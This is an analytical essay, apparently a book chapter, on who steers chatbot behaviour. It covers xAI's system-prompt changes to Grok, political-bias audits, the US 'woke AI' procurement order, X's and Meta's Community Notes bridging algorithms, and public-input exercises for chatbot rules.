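Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that users there often ask it to settle arguments. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and then made the prompt public.

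Other changes followed complaints by Musk. In June a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the system prompt instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when journalists tested that version, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

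Another time, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

These complaints differ in merit. Several studies support the original statement about violence, according to The Decoder. The replacement is about the number of incidents, not deaths, so it doesn't refute the original, and Musk's complaint gave no reason to think the original was false. The question of what most threatens Western civilization has no factual answer, and a better response would probably have set out several views instead of replacing one with another.

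Musk's wider complaint, that chatbots lean left, has more behind it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. In another study that Timoneda cites, most models also came out left of centre on questionnaires, but they took moderate positions when asked to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, so the size of the lean depends on the test. In a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time, both sides 47 per cent of the time and only the right-leaning side never. (These figures come from a Taiwanese summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).)

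Many X users on both the political left and right complained about Grok. Musk's complaints had a different effect because he owned the company that wrote Grok's instructions.

### The July failure and the measured shift

Late on 7 July 2025, an update to Grok accidentally restored some outdated instructions. They made it mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new prompt. Hardly anyone would dispute that Grok's posts were objectionable, and here it was useful that the owner could act within hours.

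On 11 July xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

*The New York Times* tested the effect of xAI's instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This is a better test than comparing Grok's old and new answers, because the reporters could vary the instructions themselves. By 11 July, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral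 answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Why instructions act faster than training

A chatbot chooses each word using probabilities that depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text in front of it. To change the weights through feedback training, the developer has to collect judgments, retrain the chatbot and test the result. The system prompt is part of the text, so the developer only has to edit a few sentences, and the next conversation starts with the new version.

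One line in a prompt can cover a whole class of questions, while teaching the same behavior through ratings would take many examples. For instance, xAI's prompt for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan or fixed-format answer to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

The weights still limit what an instruction can do. Suppose training has made a cautious answer nine times as likely as a blunt one, and a new instruction multiplies the odds of bluntness by 20. The odds become 20 to 9, and the chatbot is blunt 69 per cent of the time. On a topic where training favours caution by 99 to 1, the same instruction produces a blunt answer only 17 per cent of the time. Real instructions are less predictable, as the one-third of Grok's answers that moved left suggests. On 12 July Musk complained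 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

So the sanctioners who matter most for a quick change are the people who can edit a chatbot's instructions and the people whose complaints those editors read. An editor need not be the owner. If xAI's accounts of February and May are right, single employees changed what Grok told everyone on X. The user who objected in June had influence mainly because Musk took up the complaint. Raters matter more for how a chatbot behaves in situations its instructions don't cover, though the owner also decides on retraining.

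A company can publish the instructions it gives a chatbot, which helps outsiders because a change made through training leaves nothing as easy to read. Anyone with the old prompts and access to the model can rerun them, as the *Times* did.

### Slant in xAI's later products

Timoneda tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations. Simulated users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT mirrored whatever view the user held, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. An older version, Grok 3, had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. An average bias score can miss this kind of change because it doesn't show which users a system agrees with. Timoneda adds that outsiders usually can't tell whether training, instructions or filters produced a given behaviour,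 so the result doesn't show that Musk asked for Grok to behave this way.

A study of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is a further reason for caution. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier to estimate how conservative the author of each sentence seems. They compared the biographies of 1,614 US politicians with those on Wikipedia. For the 1,022 with congressional voting records, the average difference in November 2026 followed a simple formula:

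Shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The score runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A politician at −0.5 gets a biography about 0.05 further left than on Wikipedia, and one at 0.5 gets a biography about 0.18 further right. The rightward shift is larger, but one wouldn't expect any leftward shift from an owner who simply wanted everything moved to the right.

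Koch and Posztos also checked 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without that money, a difference well within chance. The classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so some of the measured movement may come from description.

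### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty.
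- Ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. An outcry over similar pictures from Gemini had led Google to pause the feature 17 months before the order cited this kind of picture as a reason for federal policy.

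Part of the objection is as sound as it was in 2024. The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, and few people would defend either in a chatbot. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model has to use those concepts to explain them. The parties disagree about whether the concepts describe America accurately, and the order names no right-wing dogma.

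The order's power comes from government purchasing. An agency can end a contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model, whereas the police who asked Meta to remove drill videos could only make a request. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but at the signing Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

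That December, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

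In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objected that vendors would evaluate themselves and receive the complaints about their own products. Agencies had to amend existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but the principles are not a neutral standard if they apply to DEI and not to Grok's failures.

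### What companies objected to

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, then tried to write the principles into contracts. According to MeriTalk, the agency's first draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and again gave diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of dogma.

Companies mostly argued that they could not comply, not that the government had the wrong politics. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, wrote that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts. The trade group ACT (2026) complained that the government could end contracts arbitrarily because it did not have to disclose how it would test models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors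 said they could not guarantee the neutrality of a model another company had built, and that Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, gives companies much of what they wanted. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". If an agency ends a $2 million order for cause, the vendor now owes at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

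The principles remain policy. A Pentagon memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The GSA clause still has to go through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The same companies also face government security measures that do not concern a chatbot's opinions. A June 2026 order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). In its dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, and in September it still designated the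 company a supply chain risk (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Trump blurred the distinction between security measures and disputes over opinions by calling Anthropic "woke" for refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use.

### Whether they should set the standard

If a chatbot's owner doesn't write its instructions, its behavior depends on the habits of raters and of the training text, and the raters are no more elected than the owner. A company already tells raters what to reward, so writing the system prompt extends its existing authority. Newspapers also have owners with opinions, and readers who dislike the result can go elsewhere.

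That last argument assumes that users know what they are getting. Someone who asks Grok to settle a dispute on X may not know that its owner disliked an earlier answer. Timoneda points out that whoever controls these policies can change them without notice, with no external check on their political content. Publishing the instructions helps, but few users will read them.

An elected government has a good claim to decide how the tools its own staff use should behave, much as it expects civil servants to keep party politics out of their work. It published its principles, the GSA took comments on its drafts, and voters can replace the people in charge. But winning an election doesn't show that most voters want a model to avoid the concept of systemic racism. In a joint letter, civil liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation accused the administration of using procurement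 to influence how companies develop AI (EFF (2026)). The effect on the public depends partly on how companies comply. A company can easily write a separate system prompt for government customers, as xAI's unprompted business version suggests, but if it retrains the underlying model to win contracts, the change affects everyone who uses that model.

The foundation's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could call any content they dislike "ideological". Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks the final wording still leaves some room for political misuse, though less than before.

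A fairer standard would be one that its writers would accept even if their opponents applied it. Tests with paired prompts come close. The tester makes the same request for opposing sides and checks whether the model treats them alike. Anthropic runs such a test, and the budget office's guidance mentions the method. It could have caught Gemini's refusals to draw white people, and a version that varied the user instead of the request would catch Grok agreeing only with conservatives. Neither version would settle what Grok should name as the greatest threat to Western civilization.

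## Two attempts to weight opinions on purpose: Community Notes and publicly written rules

X, the network where Elon Musk's complaints changed Grok's answers, also runs a system meant to stop any one faction from deciding what counts as misleading. Community Notes lets volunteers write short corrections to posts, but X shows a correction to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead asked roughly a thousand people what rules a chatbot should follow.

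### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter, as X was then called, started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which is still the core of the system:

1. A contributor writes a note, and other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
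2. The algorithm looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, using the formula below.
3. X shows the note if its own term, i_n, is at least 0.40. At −0.08 or lower the note counts as unhelpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's generosity. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, so it is positive when the two scores have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The note's own term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm places raters close together if they have judged the same notes alike, without any data on their politics.

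Suppose, for simplicity, that the average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and every rater has a viewpoint score of +1 (left) or −1 (right).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 100 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 1 of 5 | 18 of 20 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 101 of 105 (96%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Note's viewpoint score | 0.40 | 0.025 |
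| Note's own term | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the left's average rating gives 1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n and the right's gives 0.2 = 0.5 + i_n − f_n. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.10, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.40. Note A loses even though it has more helpful votes and a higher share of helpful votes.

If nobody on the right had rated note A, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was helpful or just left-wing. The algorithm settles this with a penalty on large numbers, which is five times as heavy for the note's own term as for its viewpoint score. The cheapest way to explain an average of 1 is then a viewpoint score of about 0.417 and a note term of about 0.083. Another thousand votes from the left would leave it there. (In reality viewpoint scores vary continuously, and the current system adds further models and checks.)

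A campaign like the Parents Television Council's would therefore mostly have raised a note's viewpoint score. The drawback is that X won't show an accurate note if nearly everyone on one side dislikes it, which gives each side something close to a veto.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The early tests were encouraging. In a December 2021 survey, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the old 84 per cent rule. Wojcik and colleagues used that same survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent. Bridging also helped Republicans most, the group the old rule had served worst. They found its notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives,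 while Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research. One study found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but these studies come from outside researchers.

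Such results don't cover misleading posts that never get a note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that X was showing 7.9 per cent of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025. It had classified only 4 per cent as unhelpful, and the other 88 per cent were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that about 30 per cent of notes that had been displayed later disappeared.

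Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post gets half its reposts in 6.25 hours on average. If the remaining reposts keep halving every 6.25 hours, about 87 per cent of them have happened by the time the note appears. So a note can halve later sharing and still make little difference to how many people see the claim.

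Some of the delay is inherent in bridging, because a note has to wait for ratings from both sides. The effort needed to check a post also matters. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that posts people judged harder to fact-check were less likely to get a note that X showed, even after adjusting for likes, reposts and followers. A complicated falsehood may therefore go uncorrected even if nobody on either side would defend it.

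### Disagreements the algorithm can't see

The algorithm gives each person one viewpoint score. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 213 million ratings with two scores per person. The first score ran roughly from political left to right. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second score improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model, while a third score added little.

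Suppose two left-wing raters disagree about nearly everything public health agencies say, but both find a note on vaccines helpful. Their agreement bridges a real disagreement, but the current algorithm treats them as two people from the same side.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. Among these, X showed 71.5 per cent of the notes that also caused little disagreement on the second score, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the notes X didn't show may have been worse. A version with two scores could also be stricter, since a note might need support from both sides of both divides. Whoever sets the number of scores partly decides which disagreements a note has to bridge, and it isn't obvious which ones those should be.

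Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is that too few people rate their notes. X shows 7.76 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, so the rule itself seems fair enough to Greek notes.

### Active raters and cautious ones

Bridging removes much of a large faction's advantage, but it does less to limit the influence of very active individuals. Each person gets one rating per note but can rate thousands of notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20 per cent of raters supplied about 80 per cent of the ratings. The most active were also more partisan in their ratings.

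The researchers reran X's published code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that X would have shown, 4,587 (3 per cent) no longer qualified. That is a lot of influence for ten people, although many of those notes were probably so close to the threshold that losing almost any ratings could have disqualified them. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much depended on these ten people.

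X also rewards raters for agreeing with the result. Since September 2022, contributors have had to build up a score by matching the eventual verdicts on notes before they can write their own. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, report that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Musk bought the company that October, so the reward was not the only change. But existing raters moved more than people who joined after the new rule, which suggests that new recruits don't explain the whole shift.

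If raters do guess the outcome and vote to match it, much as some students conformed in Willer and colleagues' wine tasting, the algorithm will find agreement that doesn't exist. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are, given their usual viewpoint, so that someone who reliably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence.

Manipulation is another risk. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, showed that coordinated groups could fake agreement between the sides. X has added defences.

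### X's own AI writer

In September 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that X showed. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs all six AI writers that dominate the system.

Human raters still decide which notes appear, under the same rule as before, and Miller and colleagues say that the program has no privileged access. X has also released its code, and all this limits the owner's power. But one company now chooses the post and the wording for about half of the notes the public sees.

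The Community Writer is an example of feedback training. X trained one of the program's models on what raters had previously found helpful. Another model predicts which posts are likely to get a note that qualifies, and the program skips most of the rest. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the prediction model passes only 17 per cent. This saves volunteers' time, but because the program learns from approval by both sides, it will tend to avoid subjects on which they rarely agree. It can also delete its own notes after as few as three or four ratings if they look unlikely to succeed, which gives early raters extra weight.

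### Meta's version

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme on 7 April 2025, when notes began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). That programme had paid outside organisations to check claims. Meta's notes use the same kind of bridging algorithm as X's.

Meta's programme started slowly. By September 2025 about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 900 (6 per cent) of them. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. He adds that more than 200 million Americans saw a note that July, but thinks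 we can learn little from the figures about whether the notes work.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tried a more direct test. He took posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and looked for notes on them. He found notes on 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts and 20.5 per cent of the X posts. Meta replied that notes now label twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers did. Both claims can be true if contributors mostly correct different things from the fact-checkers, perhaps easier or less divisive ones.

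According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion published in March 2026, a note that reaches the required score must also comply with Meta's content rules, so Meta can still block it. The Board warned that a single measure of disagreement could fail badly in countries divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste as well as politics. If the algorithm looks for agreement across the wrong divide, groups that make up a majority could agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the algorithm would count that as bridging.

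In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said it had not yet received the report it had asked for on how Meta would choose countries. Meta had promised in its *Community Notes PAO* to update the Board on its criteria. The Board also repeated that data on the American programme should come before any expansion. X publishes its code and ratings, which allowed outsiders to find the second divide and the ten influential raters. Meta gave the Board its main figures in confidence, so outsiders could not run the same checks on its system.

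### A constitution written with public input

Community Notes applies bridging to one post at a time. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, applied bridging to general rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which adapted Constitutional AI by having the public help write its list of principles, the constitution.

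1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. They also screened for some familiarity with AI.
2. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or impossible to carry out.
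4. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers kept statements that had strong support in both.
5. The organisers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions for comparing answers, and trained a model on the result.

The score used in the fourth step multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group contains 70 per cent of participants and the other 30 per cent. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 40 per cent in the smaller has 78.5 per cent support overall, but scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 75 per cent support in each group scores 0.56 and ranks higher, despite having less support overall. (Polis adjusts the figures slightly so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme score.)

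Someone who submitted twenty statements could show others more ideas, but each idea still needed other people's votes. Recruiting participants also avoided relying on whoever felt strongly enough to turn up. Together, these choices limited the influence of loud sanctioners much better than a complaint log does.

In the fifth step, the organisers merged similar statements so that a repeated idea wouldn't get extra weight. This gave them more influence than it might seem, because somebody has to decide whether "be impartial" and "show all sides" are the same idea. Participants voted on the original statements but not on the final list.

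The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Statements that split the groups were left out. For example, participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution included neither position. The chatbot still has to answer questions about such conflicts, and its answers depend on its other training.

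The researchers compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability. The two were similar on political opinions. When given contentious prompts, the public version more often reframed the subject positively where Anthropic's version refused.

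These results show that rules from the public needn't make a model worse. They are less informative about whether the public got what it wanted, because nobody asked the participants to judge the finished model against their own rules. It is also unsurprising that the models behaved alike, since the two sets of rules shared half their content.

Anthropic chose a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in 2024.

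### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In August 2025, OpenAI set out to learn where people disagreed with its public rulebook, the Model Spec. Its report *Collective alignment* describes how more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare the two rankings.

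People mostly agreed with the rulebook. Where they didn't, OpenAI turned the disagreement into proposed changes, and its staff adopted, postponed or refused each one. The adopted changes largely clarified rules OpenAI already meant to follow.

Two of the proposals OpenAI did not adopt are more revealing. Participants favored looser rules than the rulebook's on erotica for consenting adults and on political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI said the first change matched its own intentions but needed more research before release. It refused the second, citing the risk of large-scale individual political targeting.

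The refusal is defensible because a participant looking at one tailored message may reasonably see no harm in it. The danger comes from sending millions of them, which the ranking task didn't cover. But the same reasoning could justify refusing almost anything, because a company always knows something about its product that participants don't. It helps that OpenAI released the data and said which changes it had turned down and why, so outsiders can check whether its refusals follow a pattern, such as always favoring its commercial interests.

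The exercise also relied heavily on an AI model's interpretation of the rulebook. If GPT-5 misread a rule, a participant who agreed with the rule would have seemed to disagree with it, or the reverse. Clarifying the wording is a sensible response in that case, but it changes the model's interpretation more than the rule's content.

### Control over the result

Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a chatbot, rather than just provide evidence, if they are representative of the population and the designer agrees to be bound by them. The companies in these two exercises did not agree to be bound. Participants gave advice, and the companies decided which advice to take.

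| | Community Notes on X | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers who meet X's requirements | About 1,000 recruited Americans | Over 1,000 recruited people from various countries |
| Who supplies the options | Volunteers and AI writers, mainly X's own | Participants, after some starting statements from the organisers | OpenAI |
| What decides | A published formula and threshold | Support in both groups, then merging and editing | Staff review of each proposed change |
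| What the company can still do | Change the formula or the entry requirements | Decide whether to use the rules | Refuse or postpone a change |

X comes closest to binding itself, at least for individual notes. Its volunteers are self-selected and so less representative than either recruited group, but a note that passes the threshold normally appears whether or not X's owner likes it. To change the outcome, the company would have to override its published rule or change it for every note, and outsiders with the code and data would have a good chance of noticing.

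Later work on chatbot rules hasn't gone that far. In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset in which members of the public also wrote and rated the criteria for judging answers. This gives people more say over the reasons as well as the rankings, but OpenAI isn't obliged to use either. The same month Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, written mainly by its own staff.

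A company could bind itself more closely to the vote without giving up every veto. It could publish a threshold before collecting any votes, promise to adopt every rule that meets it, and allow exceptions only for stated reasons such as safety or the law. Participants would then know how much influence their votes would have, and an exception made because a rule was inconvenient would be easier to spot.

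## What gives a sanction a claim to count

A company that promised to adopt every rule with support above a published threshold would still have to decide who gets a vote and why votes should settle the matter at all. The answer depends partly on whether people's approval and disapproval make a joke appropriate or inappropriate, in which case the company only needs to measure those sanctions accurately, or are merely evidence, in which case it can measure them accurately and still misjudge the joke.

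### Whether a pattern of sanctions can be mistaken

Leibo and colleagues hold the first view, which philosophers would call constitutive. It allows for some mistakes. A stranger who reports two drag queens for trading insults has misread their convention, and a log of sixty complaints from ten people misrepresents a thousand users. But on this view, a whole society's settled pattern of sanctions can't be wrong about what is appropriate there, because that pattern determines what is appropriate.

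This is less alarming than it sounds, because their 2024 paper separates what is appropriate from what is morally good. It gives the example of slavery, which people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent, and it leaves open whether some moral truths hold everywhere. So one can consistently say that owning slaves was appropriate in a slave society and also terribly wrong. But then a company can't decide what it should do just by learning what is appropriate, since a chatbot trained perfectly on the sanctions of a slave society would have defended slavery.

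The paper's account of moral language is harder to accept. On this account, anyone who calls something moral is asserting that the community approves of it. Taken literally, this means that an early abolitionist who told slave owners that slavery was immoral was misreporting the community's opinion. But the abolitionist surely knew that opinion and thought it mistaken. Leibo and colleagues could answer that moral talk is itself a sanction, so the abolitionist was trying to change what the community sanctions. That explains why the abolitionist would say this, but not in what sense the abolitionist was right.

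A different reply is that societies also sanction improper sanctioning. Leibo and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that conventions cover who may sanction, when and why. For example, a spectator may boo a referee but not punch one. The 2024 paper describes online pile-ons, in which sharing a post takes each person almost no effort, but together the sharers deliver a massive punishment and create an illusion of unanimity. Other people may then condemn the pile-on as cruel, so a popular pattern of sanctions can break the society's own rules.

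This reply works as long as the rules about sanctioning are better than the sanctions they govern. Slave societies often punished people who criticised slavery, so their rules about sanctioning protected the sanctions that upheld it. Adding another layer of rules to govern those rules raises the same problem. The fact that sanctions can conflict doesn't show that a pattern of sanctions can be mistaken.

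The evidential view easily accounts for the abolitionist, but its defenders have to explain what sanctions are evidence of. That is straightforward for physical harm, but much less clear for something like how close to sit to another person. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese people sat farther apart while talking than Venezuelans did, and it is hard to see what would make either group wrong.

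Each view probably fits some questions, and Coyne sorts questions in a similar way. Some have answers that hold whatever anyone believes, such as whether a dose of medicine is toxic. For others, the answer consists of what a community thinks, and Coyne includes questions of offensiveness among these. On a third kind, including many political questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter.

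Neither view supports simply counting complaints. They differ when the company has properly measured the opinion of a large majority, because only the evidential view lets anyone ask whether that majority is right.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might play. In the first, *extension*, the rater judges as the designer would and saves the designer time. A designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it. In the second, *evidence*, the rater supplies information about a fact or about what the community thinks. In the third, *authority*, the raters' verdict binds the designer because of who the raters are, even if it is wrong.

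| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the work | How to merge votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designer would | Compare with the designer's own labels, or raters with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, since real communities disagree | Keep the share of each answer |
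| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with one another or with the designer | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

What raters contribute also depends on how the question is worded. Raters asked "Which answer best fits company policy?" extend the policy to a new case, while those asked "Would most people find this offensive?" give evidence about other people. Raters asked "Should the system be able to say this?" come closer to making the decision themselves.

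Agreement between raters is a good sign in some roles and a bad one in others. If 35 per cent of a community finds a joke offensive, a representative panel should disagree about it, and a company that drops the dissenters to clean its data loses that information. Agreement is more informative about facts, but only under conditions that the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Raters who misread a dialect are more likely to be wrong than right, and if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

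Authority and extension can't be combined. Suppose a company draws a random panel of citizens and then removes everyone who often disagrees with its staff, as OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors. The panel had a claim to bind the company because it represented the public independently, and the screening removes that independence. So does training the panel on the company's worked examples or overruling verdicts the company dislikes. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people should accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

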